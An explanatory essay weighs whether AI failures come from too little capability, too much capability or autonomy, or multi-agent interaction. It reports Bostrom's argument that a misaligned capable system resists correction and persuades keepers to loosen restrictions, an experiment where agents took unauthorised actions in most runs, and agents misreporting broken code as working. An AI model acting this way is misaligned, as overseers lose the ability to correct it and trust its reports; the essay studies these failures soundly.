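# Do AI failures come from too little machine intelligence, too much, or the interaction of several agents?

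## What are the three explanations, and who holds them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do harm in different ways. A self-driving car misreads a road, a program managing a company's files deletes the wrong ones, or many trading programs drive share prices down within minutes. Researchers and critics explain such harm in three ways. Some blame too little machine intelligence, meaning that the system was not good enough at the task. Others blame too much, meaning that a single system was so able, or so free to act, that people could not stop it in time. A smaller group blames interaction, where several systems together produce a result that none would have produced alone.

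Which explanation is correct matters in practice because making machines more intelligent would fix failures caused by too little intelligence but worsen those caused by too much. If failures come from how agents interact, improving each agent separately may have no effect.

### The basic terms

Many of the systems in dispute are agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models, operates in some environment and takes actions there. The word usually also implies that the system takes several steps toward a user's goal. A chatbot that answers a question about train times barely qualifies. A program is an agent in the full sense if, when asked to "get me to Leeds by noon for under £40", it searches the timetables, picks a train, fills in the form and pays.

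Capability is how well a system can do a particular task when it tries. This tie to a task is one reason to prefer the word to "intelligence". In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against ranking all minds on one line from less to more intelligent. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and consider any formula that reduces this to one number arbitrary. They expect AI systems to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and to make surprising errors even where they excel. If they are right, "too little" and "too much" are imprecise, since a system can have too little of one ability and plenty of another in the same accident.

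Autonomy is how much a system does between human interventions. A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Misalignment and low capability can look identical from outside. For example, a program that deletes the wrong folder may have misread the instruction, or it may have understood the instruction and pursued a different goal.

### Too little intelligence

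Alan Bundy, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, argued in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017) that the danger comes from machines that are too dumb. He was disputing warnings from Stephen Hawking and others about machines outgrowing humanity.

Bundy also rejects a single scale of intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not move the pieces on a physical board. Boss, a self-driving car, won a famous robot race in 2007 but could do nothing except drive. People who see a machine beat a champion assume it is clever in other ways too, as a human champion would be, so they trust it with work outside its range. For example, a medical diagnosis program might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it doesn't cover. Bundy therefore argues that designers should build systems that can detect when they reach the limits of their competence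 and warn the user.

Bundy thought that dumb machines of this sort endanger individuals but not humanity as a whole, with one exception. In 1983 Ronald Reagan and the physicist Edward Teller proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield of satellites that would detect Soviet missiles at launch and destroy them with lasers. The system would have had only seconds to respond, so no human could have approved each firing. Bundy was among the computer scientists who warned that a false alarm would probably start the war the shield was meant to prevent. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a rising moon and a flock of geese for attacks.

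That last detail counts against the slogan, though. The moon and the geese fooled systems just as dumb as Bundy feared the shield would be, and no war followed, because a person stood between the alarm and the response. The shield would have removed that person. The disaster Bundy feared required a great deal of autonomy as well as low capability.

Part of Bundy's case is also out of date. Bundy expected a "zoo" of narrow machines, each with one skill, but Feng and colleagues use as their running example a single agent that browses the web, runs code and writes documents. Bundy's claim about misplaced trust has held up better, because it requires only that machines be better at some things than others, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect this of the broadest systems too.

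Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, expressed the same view in a much-repeated line. He said people worry about computers becoming clever enough to seize power, when the trouble is really that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world." The university's news page carried a version of the line in April 2015, in UW CSE's *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence*. In a newspaper article excerpted in Arnon Grunberg's *Smart*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell traces the full sentence to Domingos's book *The Master Algorithm*. She takes it to mean that people will trust AI systems too much and give them too much autonomy without fully knowing their limits. Like Bundy, Domingos combines the machine's lack of intelligence with the power people have handed to it.

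In a 2018 Scientific American essay, *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*, Domingos described two ways in which AI systems are stupid. They lack common sense, so one might mistake a pedestrian for a plastic bag in the wind. They also tend to follow instructions too literally, so Domingos advises thinking twice before telling a self-driving car to reach the airport on time at all costs. These problems are less alike than they seem. Mistaking a pedestrian for a bag is a failure of perception that a better system would avoid, but a car that races to the airport at all costs may be driving superbly while taking its instructions too literally.

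### Too much intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom built an argument on cases like the car. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) concerns a machine that, in the definition Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Its central claim about danger is that a competent system with the wrong goal becomes more dangerous as it becomes more competent, and this also applies to lesser machines.

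Bostrom argues that how good a machine is at achieving goals does not determine which goals it has, so a very capable machine could have almost any goal, including a foolish one. But a machine is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it stays switched on, keeps that goal unchanged and acquires resources. A machine with a slightly wrong goal therefore has a reason to resist correction, and the more capable it is, the more effectively it will resist.

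In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine has the goal of making its owner happy. While it is weak, its best method is the one the owner had in mind, which is to be useful and pleasant. Once it is capable enough, it can achieve the same goal more reliably by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the owner's brain. Good behaviour in tests of the weak version was therefore never evidence of a good goal.

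Domingos's essay argues that AI systems have no will of their own, that people program their goals, that the goals stay fixed as the systems improve, and that people can check the results and confirm that the machine kept to its constraints. Most of this does not answer Bostrom, whose machine needs no will and whose argument relies on the goal staying fixed. Domingos even concedes Bostrom's main premise in the remark about literal instructions, because a machine that does exactly what its owner asked for, and not what the owner wanted, has a wrong goal in Bostrom's sense. The remaining claim, that people can check the results, is convincing for a route to the airport, which any passenger can judge, but much less convincing for work that nobody can evaluate or for actions that are over before anyone looks.

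Sceptics have also challenged the scale of Bostrom's scenario. Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a critical talk from 2016, lists the premises behind the case, including that minds far beyond the human level are possible and that computers can still get much smaller and faster. It concedes that how far a mind could surpass people is an empirical question nobody knows how to answer. A machine takeover depends on premises like these, but researchers can examine the comparative claim without them, by checking on existing systems whether a more capable model does more damage when its goal is equally wrong.

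### Capability and autonomy are two variables

"Too much intelligence" conflates how able a system is with how much it does unsupervised. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose the second independently of the first. They imagine an agent asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent's model, tools, computer and ability stay the same while the user's role varies through five levels: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the research and opens the search engine, and the agent suggests queries. A collaborator divides up a shared plan with the agent and can take over any part of the agent's work. A consultant gives guidance when asked, while the agent plans and carries out the research. The consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes but may be unable to take over.

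They also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent can use. An agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many powerful tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. In everyday talk, a system's "permissions" covers both. People can change either one without changing the model, which is the important point for deciding blame.

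Capability and autonomy therefore combine in four ways, all of them familiar:

| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability | A phone keyboard suggests the next word, and the writer picks it or ignores it. | A crude spam filter deletes messages before anyone sees them. |
| High capability | A strong language model drafts a contract, and a lawyer reads every clause before sending it. | A coding agent changes a live website overnight, and nobody reviews the changes until morning. |

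The keyboard may well be wrong more often than the spam filter, but each of its errors wastes only a second, while an error by the filter can make someone miss a job offer. The contract is safe as long as the lawyer really reads it. If the lawyer comes to trust the drafts and starts to skim, the system becomes more autonomous even though nobody has changed a setting. In the coding agent's case, if the website is down by morning, an inadequate model and the lack of a reviewer are both plausible causes, and the facts of the case alone won't show which was responsible.

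Bundy's missile shield belongs in the same cell as the spam filter, and Bostrom's superintelligence belongs with the coding agent. The two writers disagree about capability, but each describes a machine that acts where no person can intervene. Bostrom adds that a capable enough system might persuade its keepers to loosen its restrictions, and then people would no longer set its level of autonomy.

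Short of that extreme, capability and autonomy still tend to rise together, because people trust more capable systems to do more on their own. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, describes how the 2023 *Levels of AGI* scheme by Morris and colleagues explicitly links the two, with higher levels of autonomy arriving as capability progresses. The survey also found that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which hides the difference between them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that the field has no standard way to measure autonomy, and that more autonomy always means less frequent or weaker outside oversight.

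*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes a working rule for organisations, which assigns each agent a capability level and, separately, an allowed level of autonomy. The capability level "informs—but does not determine" the allowed autonomy, so a firm may give a very able agent little autonomy. The rule should also prevent a weak agent from being given too much, but only if someone applies it.

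### Interaction

Bundy, Domingos and Bostrom mostly reason about one machine at a time. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation report, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that groups of agents carry risks that individual agents do not, and that making each agent safe will not necessarily remove those risks. Agents that faithfully serve different people can still come into conflict, small errors can compound, and a group can acquire abilities that no member has. Hammond, Chan and colleagues criticize developers for still building and testing their systems in isolation.

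Hammond and colleagues limit their claim by excluding any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. The presence of several agents is therefore not enough for a failure to count. If ten agents each make a mistake that any one of them would have made alone, those are ten single-agent failures. Even under this rule, interaction and weakness are not always competing explanations. The report acknowledges that some group failures come from the agents' incompetence or vulnerability and not from their goals.

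An invented example shows how a group can go wrong when its members seem fine. Two online shops sell the same book. Shop A's program sets its price at 0.99 times shop B's, to undercut it slightly. Shop B's program sets its price at 1.25 times shop A's, because B has better reviews and expects some customers to pay extra. An engineer who tests each program against a rival price of £20 gets £19.80 from one and £25 from the other, and both look sensible. But when the programs respond to each other, A's price is multiplied by 1.25 × 0.99, or 1.2375, in every round. If A starts at £20, its price reaches about £1,400 after twenty rounds.

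The runaway price is an emergent effect, meaning a property of a group that nobody can find by testing its members one at a time. Philosophers distinguish weak from strong emergence. A weakly emergent property follows in principle from the parts and how they affect one another, but finding it requires working through the interactions or running a simulation. A line of arithmetic is enough for two pricing rules, but when thousands of agents adapt to one another, the only way may be to run the system and watch. A strongly emergent property would not follow even in principle, so someone with complete knowledge of the parts and their connections still could not deduce it.

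The case for multi-agent risk requires only the weak sense, because software agents are programs and a group's behavior results from what each one computes and what passes between them. The weak sense is also more useful here because it lets researchers test the claim. Someone who suspects that the two pricing programs are driving each other's prices up can hold one shop's price fixed and see whether the other's stops rising.

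### How a catalogue of risks files them

The best-known catalogue of AI risks, the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has headings that cover all three explanations. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks by type of hazard and harm, into seven domains with 24 subdomains. The domain for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems has separate headings for lack of capability or robustness, AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, and multi-agent risks. It also has a heading for dangerous capabilities, but there is none for excessive autonomy. The closest heading, on delegating key decisions to AI, is in a different domain, on how people and computers interact.

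Slattery and colleagues use these domains to describe kinds of harm and hazard, not to list causes, and a single risk can fall under several domains. The entries are risks that earlier writers listed, not findings from investigations of actual accidents. Only 7% of the frameworks included multi-agent risks, while more than three quarters covered the AI system safety domain in some form. These figures measure what the frameworks' writers considered, and a kind of accident can be common even if few frameworks list it.

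The repository has a second scheme, the Causal Taxonomy, which classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system caused them, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. The frameworks attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to people. These categories are also too broad to separate the three explanations. "AI system, unintentional, after deployment" fits a diagnosis program given cases beyond its ability, a car that follows instructions too literally, and the two bookshops. Slattery and colleagues say that many risks emerge from human decisions and AI behaviour together, and that their database could not capture interactions between risks.

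The explanation given for a failure can depend heavily on who is classifying it. In the flash crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Bundy mentions the crash in an article about machines that are too dumb, but blames "secret, competing and super-fast autonomous agents". Hammond and colleagues use it as a case study in how networks of systems become unstable. Bundy's phrase alone fits explanations based on weakness, autonomy and interaction. To choose among them, we would need to know whether the market would still have crashed with better programs, slower ones, or fewer trading against each other.

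## What evidence would tell the three causes apart?

Every claim about a cause raises a question about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the market would still have crashed with slower programs. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this kind of question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) quotes his description of a cause as "something that makes a difference", meaning a difference from what would have happened without it. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder, and the folder would have survived if the agent had lacked permission to delete anything. Then the permission and the mistake that led the agent to that folder were both causes of the loss.

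The same agent given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once, which makes it harder to identify the cause of a failure. Lewis later extended the theory to cover chance by defining a cause as an event without which the effect would have been much less likely. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone turns up a dial that sets how likely a bomb is to explode, and the bomb goes off. Turning the dial was a cause, even though the bomb might have exploded anyway. Researchers can apply the same idea to agents by running a task many times with the suspected cause and many times without it, then comparing the failure rates.

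### Three intervention tests

Each of the three explanations has an intervention test, which changes one suspected cause and leaves the others alone. The upgrade test replaces the model with a more capable one. The restriction test keeps the model but reduces what it may do unasked, for example by removing a tool or requiring a person's approval. This is possible because autonomy is a design choice, as Feng and colleagues showed with one agent at five levels of autonomy. The single-agent test gives the whole task to one agent instead of several.

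| If failures come from | A more capable model | Less freedom to act | One agent in place of several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little capability | Fewer failures | As many mistakes, but less harm if someone catches them | Little change |
| A single system that is too capable or too free to act | As many failures or more, and possibly worse ones | Much less harm | Little change |
| Interaction between agents | Little change, or a change in either direction | Less harm if the limit weakens the agents' effects on one another | Most failures disappear |

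The restriction test is the least informative when used alone, because a system that can't act does no harm, whatever its fault. For example, Bundy's missile shield would have been safer with either a person approving each launch or sensors that could recognise the moon.

The upgrade test has a different weakness. Developers usually make a new model more capable and also change how it is trained to follow instructions and refuse requests. If the new model fails less often, it may be better at the task or may be pursuing a better goal. Comparing two sizes of the same model reduces this problem.

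Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent's Zhuque Lab ran a version of the restriction test with the models held fixed. In *The Missing Boundary*, they gave agents legitimate jobs in a simulated environment, such as sorting a mailbox or preparing a software release. They independently varied the job's urgency, whether the summary that served as the agent's memory kept the operator's prohibitions, and whether a forbidden action was technically possible. Agents always had a permitted way to finish the job. The researchers tested five models on six kinds of job under all eight combinations of conditions, five times each, for a total of 1,200 runs.

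Agents caused little trouble when a prohibition was missing or the forbidden action was possible, but not both. When the prohibition was missing and the action was possible, they took unauthorised actions in 55% of runs. In ten other kinds of job the rate was 62%, and it fell to zero when the researchers restored the prohibitions, even though the forbidden action was still possible.

There were also no violations in runs where the forbidden action was impossible, but that result was guaranteed because Ying and colleagues counted a violation only when an agent had actually done something unauthorised. The absence of violations after they restored the prohibitions is much better evidence, because violations were still possible. It also shows that the three tests don't cover every remedy, since restoring the prohibitions gave the agent back a piece of information without changing the model,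 its permissions or the number of agents.

### When two causes act together

In the Tencent experiment, either of two changes would have prevented nearly all the violations, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause. An invented example shows that the same can happen with capability and the number of agents.

Suppose a wholesaler uses AI agents to restock a warehouse, and a run fails if the warehouse ends up with the wrong amount of stock. The wholesaler tries a weak model and a strong one, each as a single agent and as a group, and gets these failure rates:

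| | One agent | Group of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 30% |
| Strong model | 5% | 40% |

A weak agent working alone fails because it overlooks shortages, which a strong agent seldom does. But in a group, several strong agents notice the same shortage and each orders enough to fill it. Weak agents duplicate one another's orders less often because they notice fewer shortages.

The stronger model lowers the failure rate by 15 points when an agent works alone and raises it by 10 points in a group. The 25-point difference between these effects is the joint effect, which measures how much the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Comparing the arrangements gives the same difference, since moving from one agent to a group adds 10 points with the weaker model and 35 with the stronger one. Averaged across both arrangements, the stronger model lowers the failure rate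 by 2.5 points, which obscures its opposite effects on lone agents and groups.

The strong group fails in 40 of every 100 runs. A single strong agent would fail in 5, so 35 of the 40 failures, or 87.5%, are due to using a group. A group of weak models would fail in 30, so 10 of the 40, or 25%, are due to using the strong model. These shares add up to 112.5% because some failures are counted under both causes.

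Epidemiologists know this problem. Rothman and Greenland (2005) illustrate it in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* with made-up rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people per year: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 for those who only smoke, 3 for those who only drink and 12 for those who do both. Among people who do both, smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases (75%) and drinking for 8 (67%). The sum of such shares has no upper limit, because a case can have many causes and is counted in full under each.

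They also borrow an example about yellow shanks, which some strains of chicken develop when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees only one strain develop yellow shanks and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that strain but feeds some birds yellow corn and others white corn, attributes the trait to diet. Both have observed correctly, but each has varied only one of the two causes.

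The warehouse table could produce the same dispute without anyone making a mistake. A firm that has only run single agents upgrades its model, sees failures fall from 20% to 5%, and concludes that its agents were too weak. Another firm, which already has the strong model, moves from one agent to a group, sees failures rise from 5% to 40%, and blames interaction. A third firm, which runs groups, upgrades its model, sees failures rise from 30% to 40%, and concludes that its agents have become too capable. Together, the firms reach all three explanations from the previous section using figures from the same table.

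Whether two causes have a joint effect can depend on whether we compare rates by dividing or subtracting. In the cancer table, smoking multiplies the rate by four whether or not a person drinks, so there is no joint effect if we divide. There is one if we subtract, because smoking adds 3 cases among non-drinkers and 9 among drinkers. The warehouse result shows a joint effect either way, since the better model helps in one column and hurts in the other.

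Measuring a joint effect also takes many runs, because the random error in all four cells adds up. With 50 runs in each cell of the warehouse table, the 95% margin of error on the joint effect would be about plus or minus 22 points, barely small enough to distinguish an effect of 25 points from zero.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 configurations, using nine models and six benchmarks. Tools, prompts and computing budgets were kept the same. Compared with a single agent, groups ranged from 81% better on financial analysis to 70% worse on planning. In the paper's statistical model, the benefit of adding agents shrank as a single agent's success rate rose. Extra agents helped where one agent did badly and hurt once one agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks.

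In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) find that this joint effect is no longer statistically significant when related configurations are not treated as independent evidence. They also show that such comparisons can be biased. The gain from using a group is the group's score minus the single agent's score, so bad luck that lowers the single agent's score also raises the apparent gain. A plot of the gain against the single agent's score will therefore slope downward even if capability has no influence on the gain. When they measured capability on separate tasks to avoid this, the estimated slope was still negative, but the margin of error was wide enough to include both steeply negative and positive slopes. The joint effect in the published data may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the 45% figure suggests.

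### Failures that no single change prevents

Sometimes the simple test finds no cause. Suppose three warehouse agents notice the same shortage and each orders the full amount. If one of them had not ordered, the warehouse would still have received twice what it needed, so no single order was necessary for the surplus. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and their usual example is a victim whom several assassins shoot at the same moment.

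A related difficulty arises when one cause acts just before another would have had the same effect. In a much-discussed example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later, so the bottle would have broken either way. Likewise, if one agent deletes a database just before another would have, comparing outcomes won't show which one did it. Someone has to establish what happened and in what order, which investigators of real accidents usually do from execution records.

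For overdetermined cases, Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no question with a degree of responsibility. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other things that would have to change before this one made a difference. In an election won 6–5, each winning voter could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the example of an 11–0 win, where five others would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. Each of the three warehouse agents has a responsibility of 1/2, because one other agent would have to hold back first.

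These numbers show how many things someone must fix at once. They are not shares of blame, and they don't add up to 1. A firm running the weak group in the warehouse table could upgrade the model and see failures rise to 40%, or go back to one agent and still fail 20% of the time. It would have to make both changes together to learn that a 5% failure rate was possible. A tester therefore has to try combinations, as Ying and colleagues did.

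### Changing the model or changing the rules

The single-agent test is crude because it removes every effect of interaction at once, including the useful ones. A finer test keeps the group and changes the rules its members follow when sharing information. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) calls these rules an institution and compares changing them with upgrading the model. The rules determine who sees and reports what, which reports count as evidence, how the group updates its shared record, and in what form the record reaches the model that makes the final decision.

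Han writes the group's score as Y(e, I, m), where e is the test case, I is the set of rules and m is the capability of the model. The upgrade test changes m and leaves I alone. The effect of the rules is the average change in score when I changes and m stays the same:

τ(m) = average of [Y(e, I, m) − Y(e, I₀, m)]

Here I₀ is the arrangement without the new rules. A positive τ doesn't yet show that the rules work for the reason their designer had in mind, since any new procedure may add steps that give the models more time to think. Han therefore tests a second version that keeps the workflow but breaks the signal it relies on. In one task, the rules send each question to the member whose credentials match it, and in the broken version the credentials no longer show who knows what. The number that matters is the difference between the two effects:

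Γ(m) = τ⁺(m) − τ⁻(m)

The plus sign marks the working version and the minus sign the broken one. If the working rules raised accuracy by 40 points and the broken ones by 35, Γ would be only 5 points, and most of the improvement would come from the extra procedure.

The last comparison sets a weak model with good rules against a strong model without them:

C = average of [Y(e, I⁺, weak) − Y(e, I₀, strong)]

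C equals the improvement from adding rules to the weak group minus the improvement from upgrading that group's model, because the weak model's score without rules cancels out. C therefore shows which remedy does more. It doesn't measure their joint effect, which would also require the strong model's score with the rules.

Han's main experiments used two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters. The models come from different releases, so they differ in more than size. Each task had 50 test cases, which Han set aside in advance.

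In one task, a group had to find the right answer among 12 candidates using 16 clue cards, each of which gave one constraint, such as that the answer was neither K nor E. No worker had enough cards to solve the puzzle alone. Each worker copied its cards into a standard form, the system checked the copies against the originals, and the valid ones went into a shared table. Han varied how the cards were dealt:

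| How the cards were dealt | Decisive clues that reached the table | Cases where the table left one possible answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 workers, 2 cards each | 36% | 0% | 0.26 |
| 3 workers, 4 cards each | 76% | 94% | 0.96 |
| 4 workers, 4 cards each, no card dealt twice | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

With complete routing, the 8B group beat the 70B system without the rules by 0.58, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.72. Both made five model calls. A larger model can reason better from the clues it receives, but it can't use clues it doesn't receive. Accuracy in the table closely follows how often the clues left one possible answer, so missing clues limited accuracy here much more than weak reasoning did.

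Two other tasks concerned bad evidence. When invalid records entered the common pool, checking the records first gave an accuracy of 1.00, while reasoning over the contaminated pool with the same number of calls gave zero. When several reports repeated the same wrong clue, the 8B group with checking beat the 70B system by 0.68. Voting and debate did not help, because the members had all started from the same error. In a separate experiment, checking reports against the original record scored 0.50 higher than checking only their format.

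In a simulation where some members gained from lying, auditing 10% of reports roughly doubled accuracy, from 0.265 to 0.535. When audits couldn't detect a lie, punishing liars added nothing to accuracy at any of the four levels of punishment. The liars were simulated, and when Han put Llama and Mistral models in the reporting role, they were honest in all 2,400 decisions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how language models respond to audits when they have a reason to lie.

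Stronger models sometimes made the rules unnecessary. Han measured Γ for three newer models on tasks that involved keeping records up to date, routing questions to experts and judging reports. DeepSeek V3.2 still gained a great deal from working rules, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing in any of the three tasks, because it could work out the same information from the raw material. This is thin evidence about capability in general, since there were only ten cases per condition and the models came from three different developers. But it does show that a failure caused by interaction when agents run on one model can disappear when they run on another, even if the group is organised the same way.

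All these results come from artificial tasks, most of which had one known flaw and a rule designed to repair it. They show that interaction can be what limits a group, but not how often this happens in systems that people use. Agents can also check a clue card exactly, which they can't do with a colleague's estimate of a legal risk. Han also notes that equal numbers of calls don't mean equal tokens, time or money. A call to the 70B model normally takes more computation than a call to the 8B model, so this mismatch probably makes the smaller model's lead more impressive.

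### Equal computation and equal information

A comparison between a group and one agent can also mislead because the group makes more model calls. Five agents that debate for three rounds make about 15. Taking a majority vote over several attempts by a single agent will often improve on its first attempt too, without any interaction between agents.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison can matter, using results that Choi and colleagues had published for 14 model-benchmark pairings. Debate among five agents scored 0.715 on average, above the 0.670 for one attempt by one agent but below the 0.747 for a majority vote over five independent answers. Across the published studies that reported both comparisons, groups beat a single attempt in 123 cases, but in 53 of those they did no better than repeated attempts. Most of the studies in this collection were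 sceptical audits, so the proportion may be lower in the field as a whole.

Computation has no single measure, either. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources to record: tokens spent on thinking, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. Nobody can equalise all six, but a fair conclusion doesn't require it. A group must beat a single agent that had at least as much of the chosen resources to show that it helps. A single agent that did as well with no more of them is enough to show that the group doesn't help. Blaming interaction for a failure requires this second test, because an agent that avoids the failure with ten times the computation may have done so because of the extra computation.

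When groups and single models use the same amount of computation, most of the groups' advantage disappears, though not always all of it. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that two kinds of group beat repeated attempts by one model by 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with the same number of calls as one agent scored 1.5 points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain, and a team with two to three times the computation tied with the single agent.

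In the customer-service conversations that Yang and Shi simulated, groups scored 28 points lower on average than single agents when each system could write only a limited number of tokens. When they removed the limit in two test conditions, the group at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens. Part of the loss may come from poor design, since the agent that planned each group's work could not see the descriptions of the tools it was planning to use. A failure caused by poor organisation is still an interaction failure, but better organisation might fix it.

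Information needs the same care. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from a theorem called the data processing inequality. If Y is the right answer, C is everything a single agent can see, and M is the set of messages that a group produces from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary of a file can't reveal more about the answer than the file does, so a perfect reader of the whole file will do at least as well as a perfect reader of the summary. Real models are imperfect readers and lose track of details in long documents, so a group that filters the material well could still come out ahead. In Tran and Kiela's experiments with three families of models, one agent was the best or tied for the best at every thinking budget except the smallest, which left too little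 room for useful reasoning.

The theorem assumes that the single agent sees everything. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used Llama 3.1 8B to test a group whose members each saw only some of the facts. All five agents saw the same four facts, which favoured a wrong answer. Each also saw two of the six remaining facts, which together favoured the right one. Debate reached an accuracy of 0.182 and used 23,604 tokens, while one agent with all the facts reached 0.925 in a single pass and used 777 tokens.

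The same debate beat a vote among independent agents with the same partial views, but that vote scored only 0.077, and random guessing among the four options would have scored 0.25. A placebo debate, in which the agents received messages about unrelated questions, scored 0.248. The placebo serves the same purpose as Han's broken signal, and it gives no sign that the content of the real messages helped. The agents all disclosed their private facts in only 6% of cases. Han's group of agents, built on the same 8B model, required every worker to report every card, and it solved its puzzle every time. The puzzles differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but both results point to what the agents passed on as the source of the failure.

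Sometimes no single agent could have had all the information. The two bookshops from the previous section are rivals, so replacing their pricing programs with one would mean merging the shops. That would probably stop the runaway price, but it would also end the competition. Holding one shop's price fixed is the better test here because it keeps the shops separate.

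## Which failures come from too little capability?

If a failure comes from too little capability, a more capable model should fail less often. This test is hard to apply because people blame low intelligence for several different shortfalls.

Suppose a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks a coding agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation failed to arrive, so a simple retry would charge those customers twice. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show how an agent can follow an instruction and still fail the person who gave it.

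The agent could fail the owner in four ways. It might be unable to write working code. It might write code that fails and report that the code works, because it can't tell when a task is beyond it. It might misread what the owner wanted and write a retry module that works as designed but charges everyone twice. Or the seller might have promised that the agent could run a payment system without supervision when it couldn't.

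### Being unable to do the task

Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in software engineering and research, each with five requirements that a program could check, and tested twelve models on them. When the instruction spelled out every requirement, eight frontier models (those close to the best available) met all five in 61% to 83% of tasks. Four smaller open models from the Qwen and Gemma families did so in 0% to 16%.

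The small models mostly broke down before they reached the hard part. They kept repeating the same tool call, or reread files until they reached the limit on how much text a model can work with at once. Liu and colleagues audited 100 failed attempts at a version of the tasks with incomplete instructions. These breakdowns accounted for 14 of the 18 failures by small models but only 10 of the 82 by frontier models, which suggests that a better model helps with this problem.

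### Selling a system for work it can't do

In 2022, critics of AI policy argued that scholars, journalists and policymakers paid too little attention to whether AI systems worked at all. Debates about ethical deployment often skipped that question, even though a system that doesn't work can harm people even if its design is ethical.

A better model can't always fix these failures. A photograph of someone's face doesn't contain the information needed to predict whether that person will commit a crime, so a product sold to make that prediction will fail however capable its model is. Other products fail only because the models available at the time can't do the work, and a later model may be able to do it.

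Since 2022 this has happened with a lot of programming and office work, and people now often oversell agents' ability to work unsupervised. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general research tasks and simulated customer service. They measured reliability by how consistent a model's results were, how well it coped with reworded instructions and technical faults, and how well its stated confidence matched its success. The newer models were much more accurate, but reliability improved only moderately in customer service and hardly at all in the research tasks.

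### Not noticing that a task is out of reach

A system that can't do a task usually does less damage if it declines. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models decline when they should, using Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. A puzzle counted as beyond a model if the model solved it in no more than half of repeated attempts. Qwen3-32B answered a puzzle that was beyond it in 20% of cases, and declined one it could have solved in only 3.4%.

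They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in two ways. Standard training rewarded correct answers and penalised everything else, so declining cost as much as a wrong answer. The targeted training gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, and also turned failed attempts into examples of declining. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published rates of correct answers and refusals:

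| Qwen3-8B on Countdown | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 14% | 26% |
| Standard training | 64% | Under 1% | 36% |
| Targeted training | 61% | 37% | 2% |

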